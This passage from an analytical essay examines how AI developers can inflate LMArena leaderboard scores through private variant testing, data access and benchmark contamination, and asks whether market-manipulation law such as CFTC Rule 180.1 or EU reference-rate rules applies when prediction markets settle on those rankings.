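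Meta broke no known rule by testing 27 variants, and Arena's own policy kept the unreleased ones off the leaderboard. Readers could still be misled, because they saw one score and could not know how many others Meta had seen first. In the version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the NeurIPS conference accepted in 2025, the abstract does not name Meta. It reports that "one provider" tested 27 private variants before releasing one model, which ranked second.

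### The best of 27 equal models

Suppose all 27 variants had been equally good. Their scores would still have differed by chance, and Meta could have published the highest. Singh and colleagues estimate the standard error of an Arena score, the typical size of its chance error, as

$$\sigma \approx \frac{347.4}{\sqrt{n}}$$

points, where *n* is the number of votes on the model and its opponents are about as strong as it is. With 3,000 votes, the number that both they and Arena use in their estimates, the standard error is 6.3 points. The formula agrees well with the margins Arena prints. For the leader of 18 November 2026, with 4,273 votes, it gives a 95% margin of 10.4 points, and Arena printed 10.

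The best of several scores tends to be a lucky one. If a single score has probability F of falling below some level, then 27 independent scores all fall below it with probability F to the power 27. Averaging over all levels gives the expected value of the highest score,

$$E[\text{best}] = \mu + \sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,N\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz$$

where μ is the true score that all the variants share, *N* is the number of variants, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the normal distribution. For *N* = 27 the integral comes to 2.00. The published score would therefore be about two standard errors too high on average, or 12.7 points at 3,000 votes, without any variant being better than the rest.

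The excess shrinks as the released model collects new votes, because Meta could not choose among those. If Arena keeps the *n* old votes in the calculation, *m* new votes reduce the excess to roughly *n*/(*n* + *m*) of its original size.

| Equal variants tested | Expected excess, in standard errors | Excess at 3,000 votes | After 3,000 fresh votes | After 17,000 fresh votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
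| 2 | 0.56 | 3.6 points | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.8 points | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 12.7 points | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14.3 points | 7.1 | 2.1 |

LMArena's own estimate is close to this. It reported that luck added around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes in a simulation seeded with real Arena data. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 points for the same case, but their approximation, σ√(2 ln *N*), overshoots when *N* is this small. Allowing for that, the two estimates are only a few points apart.

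They disagree more about whether the effect matters. LMArena called it minimal and stressed that it falls to zero as new votes arrive. That is correct in the long run, and a 12.7-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only 51.8%. But Carbon led Argon by only 11 points in November 2026, so luck of this size could decide first place. Companies also announce their scores at launch, before many new votes have come in.

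LMArena offered a partial remedy. It had been listing pre-tested models once they had 2,000 votes, when the score of the best of 27 equal variants would be about 15.5 points too high. It said that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the listed model's score as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. By the arithmetic above, about half of the excess would still be in the score when LMArena removed the label.

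### When the variants really differ

A developer's variants usually differ in quality, and choosing among them can raise a score much more than choosing among equally good ones. The first version of the study put the gain at around 100 points. The revised text gives about 50 points for 20 variants, although its summary box still gives about 100 points for 10.

In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note issued with its reply, Arena objects that the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen, and that this choice produced the result. The revised simulation generates battles and fits the Bradley–Terry model to them, but it still depends on an assumption about how much variants differ. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of roughly 25 points between their true scores.

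The note's other, more important objection is that the best variant's high score can reflect a better model as well as luck. Only luck makes the score wrong. If the variants' true scores had a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant had 3,000 votes, the best of 27 would score about 42 points above the average variant. About 38 of those points would be a real advantage with voters, and only 4 would be luck. LMArena argued that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. In an earlier statement reported by The Decoder, its team called models optimised for people's preferences "a positive thing".

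This defence works if the company releases the variant that won. Meta published the score of one version of Maverick and released another, so the public version need not have had any of the advantage gained by choosing or tuning the Arena version. Even when a company releases the winning variant, the ranking can be unfair. Singh and colleagues showed in a simulation that a weaker family of models can outrank a stronger one if its developer picks the best of many variants and the rival submits only one.

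The researchers also tried the strategy on the live site. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling Arena they were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four models ranked between them. Two different variants of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a company exploits such noise when it publishes only the better result. The experiment is weaker evidence of how large the benefit would be in practice, because it involved two pairs of models and the margins of error were around 20 points or more. The intervals for the 32B variants also overlapped, so chance may explain much of their gap.

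### Unequal battles and unequal data

Private variants also bring a company more data, because every battle sends a user's prompt to the competing models. A company that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt the model receives, but one whose model runs on someone else's servers can ask Arena for only 20% of the data on its own models. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

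Singh and colleagues estimated each provider's share of Arena's data from the number of battles its models appeared in. Google received 19.2% and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. Another 41 models with fully open licences received 8.9%.

LMArena objected that the study put open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. But the 8.8% covers only fully open models, and the study's two open categories add up to 38.6%, so the two sides disagree mainly about which models to call open. LMArena's reply doesn't settle whether it is unfair for two companies to receive two-fifths of the data.

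The researchers also compared how often Arena showed each model. At their peaks, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in 34% of the battles the script recorded in a day, while models from the startup Reka and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI never reached 3.5%. These peaks come from small daily samples. Google's model appeared in 52 of 152 battles on 31 January, and OpenAI's in 34 of 100 on 28 February, a day after the date in the name of its GPT-4.5 model. New models need votes quickly, so a peak is weak evidence of how often Arena showed a model during the rest of the year.

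LMArena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. That may be reasonable for a website, but it differs from the sampling rule Chiang and colleagues had published, which favours the pairs whose scores are least certain. Singh and colleagues saw no evidence that LMArena was using that rule.

Arena was also retiring models without announcing it. Its public code listed 47 models as retired, but the team found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by March and April 2025. The retirement rate differed fairly little by type of model, at 80% for closed models, 87.8% for open-weight ones and 89% for fully open ones. Some of the removals did not appear to meet Arena's published criteria. If they didn't, it was Arena that departed from a rule, not an AI company.

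Retiring a model can change the ranks of those that remain. Bradley–Terry compares models that haven't been matched directly by using their results against shared opponents, which works only if conditions stay much the same. On Arena, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a retired model's results still reflect the old mix of prompts.

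Singh and colleagues illustrated the problem by simulating four models on two kinds of task, with the second kind gradually replacing the first. When they removed one model halfway through, the final ranking differed from the one they got by keeping all four. They invented the win rates to show the effect, so the simulation does not measure how many of Arena's real ranks were wrong. LMArena said it would mark retired models explicitly.

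### Training on Arena's prompts

A company with a large stock of Arena prompts can train its next model on them. This helps because many questions recur, though Arena's supply of new ones should limit the benefit. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or about 9% counting near-copies.

To measure the benefit, the team trained three versions of one of Cohere's smaller base models, which differed only in whether Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. Each version answered the 500 questions of ArenaHard, a test built from difficult Arena prompts, and GPT-4o compared its answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The version without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the 30% version won 42.7% and the 70% version won 49.9%, a relative gain of 112% over the version without Arena data. On MMLU, a general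 multiple-choice test, the three scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Training on Arena data improved the model's results on Arena-style questions but not on the general test.

LMArena answered that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the 112% gain was not a gain on Arena itself. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. But a correlation across many models does not guarantee that a model trained for the test will do equally well with voters. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps a model on Arena-like questions, but it only weakly indicates how many places a company would gain on the leaderboard.

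It also does not show that any company had done this, though Singh and colleagues thought it likely, given the rewards for a high rank. Using people's questions to build a model that answers them better is ordinary product development, and they did not identify an Arena rule against it.

### Leaked questions and FrontierMath

Tests with an answer key are open to contamination. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI disclosed that parts of BIG-bench, a large public collection of test tasks, had accidentally got into the model's training data. OpenAI found the leak through its own checks and left BIG-bench out of its published results, so the leak did not mislead anyone who relied on them.

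Outsiders usually can't run such a check because developers seldom publish their training data. Beebom mentions a February 2025 accusation that Meta mixed test data into its training text. Accusations like this are hard to prove or refute without access to the text.

A different problem arose with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for it. On 20 December OpenAI announced a record score for its new model o3, and the public learned the same day that OpenAI had paid for the test. The post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* pointed out this timing and said that the first four versions of the FrontierMath paper had not mentioned OpenAI's support and that mathematicians who wrote the problems had not been told.

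Epoch AI confirmed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the questions and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50, which Epoch AI would hold back. Epoch AI's contract required it to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing the company's role. But Epoch AI acknowledged that it could have told contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and that it should have communicated with them better.

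Epoch AI also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Access alone doesn't show that OpenAI broke that promise. But a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, by testing several internal versions and releasing the one that scores highest, much as Meta could with its variants on Arena. The reserved problems were meant as a safeguard, but bruce pointed out in *bruce's Shortform*, on a discussion forum, that they did not yet exist when Epoch AI first referred to them.

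No public rule required either organisation to disclose the arrangement, and Epoch AI was keeping to its contract. The lack of disclosure could have misled the mathematicians, some of whom might have declined the work if they had known, and anyone who thought o3's score came from an independent test.

Epoch AI has since promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they take part, and to publish such agreements from the start. Under its plan for the 50 reserved problems, OpenAI still gets the questions and could work out the answers itself, so the safeguard continues to depend partly on OpenAI's promise not to train on them.

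## The case that manipulation law already applies when bets settle on a leaderboard

Meta's tuned model and OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath broke no known public rule. But the CFTC claims authority over bets on Arena's ranking, so a person who places one and then deceptively tries to change the result may already violate Rule 180.1. This argument needs no new law and no analogy between votes and shares. It does depend on whether the bet counts as a swap, which federal appeals courts disagreed about in 2026, and it covers only gaming connected in some way to a bet.

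### The contracts and where they trade

Kalshi and Polymarket both run monthly markets on Arena's text leaderboard, using the version without style control. A Kalshi contract names one model, while a Polymarket contract names a company and pays out if any of its eligible models comes first. According to DeFi Rate, Kalshi checks the leaderboard for its December 2026 market at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on the 31st, two hours before Polymarket does. A lead that lasted only that morning could decide one market and not the other.

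Kalshi settles on a column called "Rank (UB)", which appears to be the best place a model could hold given its margin of error. When several models share first place in that column, Kalshi pays on the one with the highest Arena score. The highest-scoring model is always among those tied, so Kalshi always pays on it, however wide the margins are. Polymarket also breaks ties by score, down to the unrounded decimals, and then by alphabetical order of company names. Even when the votes cannot separate the top two models, as on 18 November 2026, a contract on one pays a full dollar and a contract on the other pays nothing.

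Trading was heaviest in the winter of 2025–26 and has since fallen a long way.

| Month | Polymarket volume | Kalshi volume |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $4.7 million | $0.28 million |
| December 2025 | $36.3 million | $0.47 million |
| February 2026 | $22.5 million | $3.23 million |
| June 2026 | $22.3 million | $0.06 million |
| August 2026 | $3.3 million | $0.16 million |
| October 2026 | $4.2 million | $0.10 million |

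Trading volume peaked in December 2025 on Polymarket and in February 2026 on Kalshi. Over the fifteen months to October 2026, DeFi Rate's figures add up to about $202 million on Polymarket and $12 million on Kalshi. The two totals are not strictly comparable, because DeFi Rate counts every Kalshi contract at its one-dollar face value, even if the buyer paid three cents for it.

Most of this money was probably outside the CFTC's direct supervision. Kalshi is a designated contract market, an exchange that the CFTC registers and oversees. Polymarket also has a registered American exchange, Polymarket US, but its original site is offshore and unregistered. Polymarket closed that site to Americans after the CFTC fined it $1.4 million in 2022. DeFi Rate lists the two Polymarket venues separately, and its Polymarket volumes appear to be for the offshore site.

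### What the CFTC has done

In February 2026 the CFTC's enforcement staff published an advisory on prediction markets. *CFTC Issues Prediction Markets Enforcement Advisory* (Giancarlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) lists the offences it covers, including trading on misappropriated information, wash sales, fraud and manipulation. The advisory drew on two cases that Kalshi had handled itself. In one, Kalshi fined a political candidate $2,246.36 for betting on his own candidacy, which the CFTC's staff classed as possible fraud and manipulation. In the other, it fined a video editor $20,397.58 for betting on the YouTube channel that employed him, which the staff classed as possible misuse of confidential information.

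Kalshi had charged the candidate under its own Rule 5.17(z). The rule bars trading by anyone who has any influence on a contract's outcome, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence". Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* (2026) calls it far broader than anything in the Commodity Exchange Act or the CFTC's regulations. Read literally, the rule bars anyone who votes on Arena from trading Kalshi's leaderboard contracts, even if every vote is honest. Kalshi enforces the rule even over small sums. In April 2026 it suspended two more candidates for five years each, although, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, each had bet less than $100 on their own race.

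The CFTC's own first cases concerned inside information. In April 2026 it sued Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an American soldier who had helped plan the operation that removed Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The CFTC alleged that he used classified information to make more than $404,000 on Polymarket, and federal prosecutors in New York charged him the same day. The CFTC and the same prosecutors also brought cases against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, over bets on the company's "Year in Search" rankings.

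On 31 July the CFTC settled its first manipulation case in a prediction market. George Santos, a former member of Congress, had traded on whether he would attend the State of the Union address on 24 February. He began buying "yes" contracts on 12 February. Ten days later he asked his followers on X what kind of suit he should wear to the speech, the price rose sharply, and he sold at a profit. The next day he posted that his journey had become a nightmare, and the price fell. He then posted a video insisting that he would attend, and the price rose again. About 40 minutes later he began buying "no" contracts. On the day of the speech he posted about watching it from an airport, then sold those contracts at a profit.

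Santos had traded on his own plans, and a person cannot misappropriate information from himself. Akin Gump thinks this is why the CFTC charged manipulation rather than insider trading. The CFTC found that he had violated Rule 180.1 by trading a contract whose outcome he could influence and acting to move its price, including with misleading posts. He gave up about $17,500 in profit, paid a penalty of the same size and accepted a three-year trading ban. The law firm Foley & Lardner notes that he did not admit wrongdoing, and that the exchange had spotted the trades and referred them to the CFTC.

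More cases have followed, including one in September in which a KPMG employee reportedly faced charges over bets on the accounting firm's clients (Tupikova, 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*).

### Fake streams and a paid-out bet

The false number one on Spotify in June 2026 resembles a rigged leaderboard more closely than any of these cases does, because somebody changed the settlement source itself. *'The Whistleblower' Explains* (Davies, 2026) gives the fullest account. Davies is the bettor who raised the alarm and knows the details, but he also lost $4,500 on the song and has a grievance against Kalshi.

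Davies first became suspicious because of two other songs, Olivia Dean's "Man I Need" and Drake's "Janice STFU". In the last weekend of June, both gained streams in the United States and nowhere else. Of about 200 songs on both the Saturday and Sunday charts, 195 lost streams on the Sunday, while these two gained. Polymarket's trades are public, and Davies found one account there that held more than 100,000 contracts on Dean and more than 20,000 on Drake. He traced the username to an old advertisement for a service that boosted streams. He accepted that none of this proved who was behind the surge.

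Davies sent his evidence to Kalshi's chief executive and its head of enforcement, Robert DeNault, and asked them to investigate before paying out. DeNault replied that Kalshi was examining the matter but that the main problem lay with Polymarket. Malcolm Todd's "Earrings" topped the next chart, instead of Dean or Drake, after jumping by about 70% in a day.

Polymarket had no contract on "Earrings", so nobody could have profited from its win there. On Kalshi, open interest in the song (the value of outstanding contracts) had grown from $2,000 to more than $70,000 in the preceding days, while open interest in other songs with little chance of winning had not grown. Davies wrote to DeNault again. DeNault answered that only Spotify could tell whether the streams were real, and that others had suggested plausible innocent reasons for them. Kalshi paid out within minutes. The next day Spotify removed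 523,000 streams.

Published accounts disagree on some details. The Next Web describes the contract as a bet on the most-streamed song of June, with about $3 million traded. Davies describes it as a bet on who would have a number one that month. Davies's description is more likely to be right, because one day at the top would not make a song the most streamed of the month. Davies also says that Spotify never corrects a past daily chart, but Gil (2026), in *Spotify Removes Fraudulent Streams Amid Suspicious Kalshi Bets*, reports that updated charts appeared on the Wednesday. If Davies is right, the false result is still in the source that Kalshi used.

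No charges over the streams appear to have become public by early December 2026, but their absence is weak evidence about whether the law applies. The CFTC took five months to settle with Santos even though he had posted under his own name, and whoever ran these bots is still unknown.

### A trader who rigs the votes

Suppose a trader buys 10,000 Kalshi contracts on a model and then uses bots to vote for it on Arena. Under Rule 180.1, the CFTC would have to prove a deceptive act, intent or recklessness, and a connection with the contracts.

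Arena counts each fake vote as one visitor's honest choice between two anonymous answers, and Kalshi pays out on the resulting rank. A defence lawyer could argue that the trader deceived Arena, not the people on the other side of the bet. But in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), a securities case, the Supreme Court upheld a fraud theory against a lawyer who had deceived the source of his information rather than the people he traded with. The CFTC said when it adopted Rule 180.1 that securities precedents would guide it. In the leaderboard case, the deception also directly causes the other traders to lose money.

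The trader's position makes intent easier to prove, because it gives the trader a motive to cast thousands of votes for one model. The votes are also closely connected with the contract. In *SEC v. Zandford* (2002), the Supreme Court required only that the fraud and the securities transaction "coincide". The CFTC reads its own rule as covering deception both when someone buys a swap and while it is pending, so votes cast after the purchase would count.

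The CFTC would not have to show that the votes changed the ranking, because the rule covers attempts. The Reddit user who claimed in 2025 to have rigged Arena for profit could not defend themselves by showing that Arena had filtered out all their votes. They said they had bet on Polymarket, and trading there might give them a better defence.

For swaps, the Commodity Exchange Act applies to activity abroad only if it has a "direct and significant connection" with American commerce or breaks rules against evasion. The CFTC's suit against Van Dyke concerns trades on Polymarket, so the agency considers at least some activity on that site within its reach. But Van Dyke is an American soldier accused of misusing American secrets. A foreigner who bet offshore and rigged votes on an American website would be a harder case, and no court appears to have decided such a case.

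The rule also bans false market reports, but the CFTC would have little reason to rely on that ban when the general ban on fraud is available. An opinion on which chatbot gave the better answer is not obviously market information. The CFTC did punish banks for false LIBOR submissions under a similar provision, but those submissions were statements about the cost of borrowing.

The main weakness of the case against the vote-rigger is that it is untested. Santos settled, so no judge had to decide whether the CFTC had read the rule correctly. His deception was also simpler, because he misled traders directly with statements about his own plans.

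### A lab employee who bets before a release

Staff at an AI company know when the next model will come out, and they may know how its private variants have scored on Arena. The Information reported in December 2025 that a handful of Polymarket accounts had bet that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000. The timing raised suspicions that the bettors had inside knowledge, but it does not show who held the accounts.

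Leaderboard contracts offer similar opportunities. In July, September and October 2026, every model contract that Kalshi had listed settled "no". Kalshi does not list every model that might come first. An employee who knew that a strong unlisted model was about to appear could therefore have bought "no" on all the listed ones, though nobody has shown that this happened.

Rule 180.1 forbids trading on secret information only if the trader obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source, which the CFTC has to show. An employee who secretly bets on the employer's release plans does this. The employee's state of mind is rarely in doubt, and the bet itself meets the requirement that the deception be connected with a contract. The Spagnuolo case is very close, since it also concerns a technology company's employee, internal data and a public ranking.

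An AI company that bet on its own model would be in a stronger legal position than its employee. As Giancarlo and colleagues explain, derivatives law has long allowed businesses to trade on their own secrets, such as an oil company's forecasts of its own production. If the AI company bought contracts on itself the day before a genuine release, it would betray nobody's confidence, and the release would not deceive anyone. Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*, treat trading on an event the trader can influence as a separate risk from misusing confidential information. Kalshi's Rule 5.17(z) would forbid the company's trade, but the CFTC would probably need something more to act against it, such as misleading posts like Santos's.

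Insider trading cheats other bettors, but it leaves the leaderboard accurate. So rules against it protect the contracts but do little to stop anyone from gaming a rank.

### A lab that games its rank without betting

Nobody has shown that any company testing private variants on Arena held a contract on the result. Deception would be hard to prove in most of this testing because Arena allowed it. In *CFTC v. Kraft Foods* (2015), a federal judge in Illinois read Rule 180.1 as covering only manipulation that involves fraud. A company that tested 27 variants within Arena's rules and made no false statement about them would probably not have violated Rule 180.1.

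A harder case is a company that lies, for example by announcing that the model at the top of Arena is the one on sale when it is not. A court would have to decide whether the lie was "in connection with" the contracts that other people were trading. Under the wording of *Zandford*, it seems not to have been, because the company made no trade for the lie to coincide with.

An older case, *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), points the other way. A federal appeals court considered a mining company's misleading press release about an ore discovery and held that a false statement can be connected with share trading if the company made it in a manner reasonably calculated to influence investors, even if the company itself did not trade. An AI company knows that people bet on Arena's ranking, and a false claim about its model could easily influence them.

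But Texas Gulf Sulphur was addressing investors in its own shares, while an AI company announcing a rank is mainly addressing customers. If a statement counted as commodities fraud whenever some bettor might rely on it, any false product claim could qualify once an exchange listed a contract on the product. For example, a studio that misled the press about a film's release date would be liable to the CFTC. A court would probably look for a closer link to the betting, such as a message in which staff discussed how a particular market would settle, or a tip to a friend who then placed a bet.

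### Whether the contracts are swaps

All of this assumes that a bet on Arena's ranking is a swap or another contract that the Commodity Exchange Act covers. The CFTC's claim to authority over event contracts rests mainly on the part of the swap definition that covers events "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". States that want to apply their gambling laws to Kalshi's sports contracts reject that claim, and three federal appeals courts ruled on the dispute in 2026.

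The Third Circuit ruled first, on 6 April, when a divided panel held that Kalshi's sports contracts were probably swaps and that federal law displaced New Jersey's gambling laws, as Paul Weiss' *A Divided Third Circuit Holds That the CFTC Has Exclusive Jurisdiction* reports. On 28 August the Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result for Nevada. Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Casts Uncertainty Over Prediction Markets for Sports Event Contracts* attributes this partly to a distinction between swaps, which transfer a risk that someone already has, and sports bets, which create a new one.

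The Sixth Circuit then decided *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026) on 25 September, in cases from Ohio and Tennessee. The judges held that Kalshi had not shown that its sports contracts were swaps. They added that even if the contracts were swaps, the federal statute would not displace the two states' gambling laws.

For manipulation, the only question that matters is whether the contracts are swaps. If they are, the CFTC can pursue someone who rigs the result, even if states may also regulate the contracts. The Supreme Court could therefore resolve the states' dispute with Kalshi without deciding whether Rule 180.1 covers the bets.

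None of the three rulings concerns AI. The Ninth Circuit treated sports separately from other subjects and, according to DeFi Rate's *Ninth Circuit Deals Kalshi Major Blow*, sent Kalshi's election contracts back to the lower court. A change at the top of Arena has commercial consequences for AI companies and their customers, which seems to satisfy the plain words of the statute. But sport has large commercial consequences too, and two courts still ruled against Kalshi.

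The Ninth Circuit's distinction would cause the CFTC more trouble. A small firm that resells one company's models has something to lose if a rival takes first place, and could use a contract to insure against that loss. But most people who bet on the leaderboard probably have nothing at stake until they place the bet. The CFTC would have a better chance in the Third Circuit than in the Ninth, which includes California, where researchers founded Arena.

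The prosecution of Van Dyke raises the same question in a criminal court. Morvillo Abramowitz's *A Swap By Any Other Name, Part II* (2026) describes him as testing the limits of the Commodity Exchange Act. The CFTC has sued him partly under a provision that bans using secret government information to trade swaps, so that claim can succeed only if the Maduro contracts are swaps. The fall of a government that controls large oil reserves has more obvious economic consequences than a change in the top-ranked model on Arena. A ruling against the government would therefore make it look very doubtful that leaderboard contracts are swaps, but a ruling in its favor would not settle their status.

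The CFTC is trying to strengthen its position by writing rules. On 9 October it proposed to write certain event contracts into the definition of a swap, as Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Seeks Public Comment On Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) reports. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* says the contracts cover sports, politics and culture. Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*, reports a companion rule that excludes bets with licensed bookmakers. This exclusion addresses the objection that, on the CFTC's reading, the same broad words would turn every ordinary sports bet into a swap.

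Kalshi has asked all the judges of the Sixth Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the new proposals undermine the September ruling. The proposals may not help Kalshi much, because *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) requires federal courts to decide for themselves what a statute means rather than defer to an agency's reasonable reading of it.

The Supreme Court may decide the question. By 9 November it had three petitions before it from the appeals court cases, according to Vladeck (2026) in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*. Vladeck expects the justices to take up the question, and Ohio and 38 other states have urged them to hear New Jersey's case. Utah has charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies under the state's gambling laws, a day after the CFTC sued to stop the state from enforcing those laws.

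If the courts decide that these contracts are not swaps, the CFTC could still argue that they are futures, which Rule 180.1 also covers. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) notes that an exchange can structure an event contract as a future. The futures argument has had far less attention in court than the one about swaps.

### Whether exchanges may list the contracts

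The Commodity Exchange Act also requires an exchange designated as a contract market to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The exchange makes this judgement itself at first, because it can list a new contract without the CFTC's prior approval by certifying that the contract complies with the law.

Kalshi could defend its leaderboard contracts by citing Huang and colleagues' estimate that an attacker needs about 45,000 battles to move the runner-up into first place. But an attacker would probably need fewer in a closer race or with a newly released model. The Spotify chart also draws on an enormous number of streams, and someone still pushed a song to first place for a day. Whether Arena is "readily" susceptible depends largely on how well it filters out fake votes, which outsiders cannot measure.

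In June 2026 the CFTC proposed a rule that might seem to address this problem. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that the agency would weigh a "particular risk" of manipulation when deciding whether a contract is contrary to the public interest. The agency would also count unclear settlement terms and opportunities for insiders against a contract.

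However, the proposal would probably not affect leaderboard contracts. The CFTC can make these public-interest decisions only about contracts that involve illegal activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or a similar activity that it names by rule. The proposed definition of gaming covers rule-governed activities that people do for recreation or to entertain others, with results that depend on the participants' luck, skill or athletic ability. That includes sport but not elections or awards, and a ranking of software by public vote looks more like an award than a sports match.

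Comments on the proposal closed on 27 July, and the CFTC had apparently not adopted a final version by early December. Until it names further activities, the general duty to avoid easily manipulated contracts is the main federal limit on listing bets on Arena. The Congressional Research Service found in June that the agency's current leadership had not opened a public-interest review of any event contract.

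### Europe's rules on reference rates

An EU provision could go further than Rule 180.1. After the LIBOR scandal, the EU added a ban on manipulating reference rates to its Market Abuse Regulation. Article 12 forbids supplying inputs to a reference rate that a person knew or ought to have known were false, as well as any other behaviour that manipulates the rate's calculation. The person does not have to hold a contract that depends on the rate, so an AI company that rigged a ranking covered by Article 12 purely for publicity could break the rule.

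Arena's ranking fits part of the regulation's definition of a reference rate quite well. The definition covers published figures regularly calculated by applying a formula to prices or "other values, or surveys", and Arena regularly applies a formula to people's votes. The figure must also determine what someone owes under a financial instrument, which is doubtful here. Some event contracts may qualify as derivatives under EU law, but a national authority could just as well treat them as gambling. The Next Web reports that Kalshi and Polymarket have both met resistance from European regulators over their licences. No EU authority appears to have ruled on whether a leaderboard can be a reference rate.

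The United Kingdom kept its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU, so the same doubt arises there. It is also an offence in Britain to make misleading statements to influence a reference rate, but this covers only rates that the Treasury has named, and Arena's ranking is not one of them.

British gambling law would be simpler to apply, because prosecutors would have to show that the bet was gambling but not that the contract was a financial instrument. Section 42 of the Gambling Act 2005 makes cheating at gambling a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Cheating includes deception or interference in connection with any "event or process to which gambling relates", which would cover a bettor who rigged Arena's votes, whether or not the bet paid off.

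## The case for using manipulation concepts where no bet is involved

A company can game its rank to win customers even when no one has bet on the ranking. The laws on event contracts would then probably not apply, but customers may still end up with the wrong model. One response would be to protect the ranking itself, as Britain and the EU now protect some reference rates, by forbidding people to distort it whether or not anyone has bet on the result.

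No published work appears to propose applying manipulation concepts to AI leaderboards as a whole when no bet is involved. Legal writing on AI and manipulation mostly treats AI as a tool for moving financial markets. The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* (2025), which summarises an article by the law professor Tom Lin, opens with a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon that set off $500 billion in stock market losses within minutes. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) is closer to the subject, but it uses the theory of elections, treating each dataset in a multi-part AI benchmark as a voter and each model as a candidate. It examines how many of the datasets a developer would have to train on to reach the top, but does not address who should be liable for rigging a ranking. A legal argument has to start from the scholarship on reference rates.

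### A number that strangers rely on

A developer who picks a model from the top of Arena relies on strangers to judge the answers honestly and on companies to enter the same models they sell, but can check neither. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* cites earlier work linking leaderboard rank to commercial adoption, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) calls AI benchmarks an important lever for marketing. The companies with the most to gain from a high rank also choose which models to enter, and their employees can vote.

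A farmer who never trades futures may still check futures prices before deciding what to plant, and the Commodity Exchange Act protects those prices in their own right. The argument is that a leaderboard deserves similar protection because so many people with no model on it act on its rankings.

In *Benchmark Manipulation*, the law professor Verstein (2015) explains why published figures attract manipulators. Moving the world price of oil takes an enormous purchase, but contracts usually refer to a published figure based on a small part of the market, which a trader can distort far more cheaply. In the currency market, where people trade about $5 trillion a day, the leading published exchange rates used trades from one venue in a two-minute period. Arena's leaderboard as a whole is hard to sway because anyone can vote on any subject, but a new model's score can rest on a few thousand votes.

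Verstein compares benchmarks such as LIBOR to weights and measures. A market needs buyers and sellers to disagree about what corn is worth, but they all benefit from agreeing on what a bushel is. People who argue about AI models also benefit from a common measure. The comparison is weaker for leaderboards in one respect, because a developer who distrusts Arena can immediately look at another leaderboard, while a bank with thousands of contracts tied to LIBOR could not easily stop using it.

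That difference matters a great deal to Verstein's argument, which separates informational uses of a published figure, where people may ignore it, from "hardwired" uses, where a contract or law makes it binding. In *Gulf Oil v. Eastern Airlines* (1975), an oil company had agreed to sell jet fuel at a price tied to a published figure. The market price rose sharply while the figure stayed low, and the court held the company to the contract despite the company's complaint that it was receiving less than half the real price. Without bets, Arena's ranking is almost entirely informational. It could become hardwired in other ways, for example if an AI company tied staff bonuses to its rank or a government contract required a model from the top ten.

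*The Graded Kilobyte* (2026), which proposes a commodity market in AI inference (the computing work of running a model), draws the line in the same place. It concludes from LIBOR that an index used to settle contracts should be verifiable, backed by records and independent of anyone whose money depends on it. Where a grade involves judgement, the paper proposes that supervision begin when the index starts to settle contracts. Arena's scores depend almost entirely on judgement, so by this standard the ranking needs supervision only once people bet on it.

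A supporter of applying manipulation law where no bet is involved can reply that distorted information still harms people, and that existing law misses some of this harm. Verstein thinks fraud law fits reference rates badly for two reasons. A party to a contract hardwired to a rate has to pay whether or not they believe the rate, so they have not relied on a lie in the usual sense. A trader can also often bias a rate without making a false statement. Reliance is less of a problem for leaderboards, because a developer who chooses a model by its rank relies on that rank. But a company can bias a ranking without lying, and the LIBOR cases show how hard that can make prosecution.

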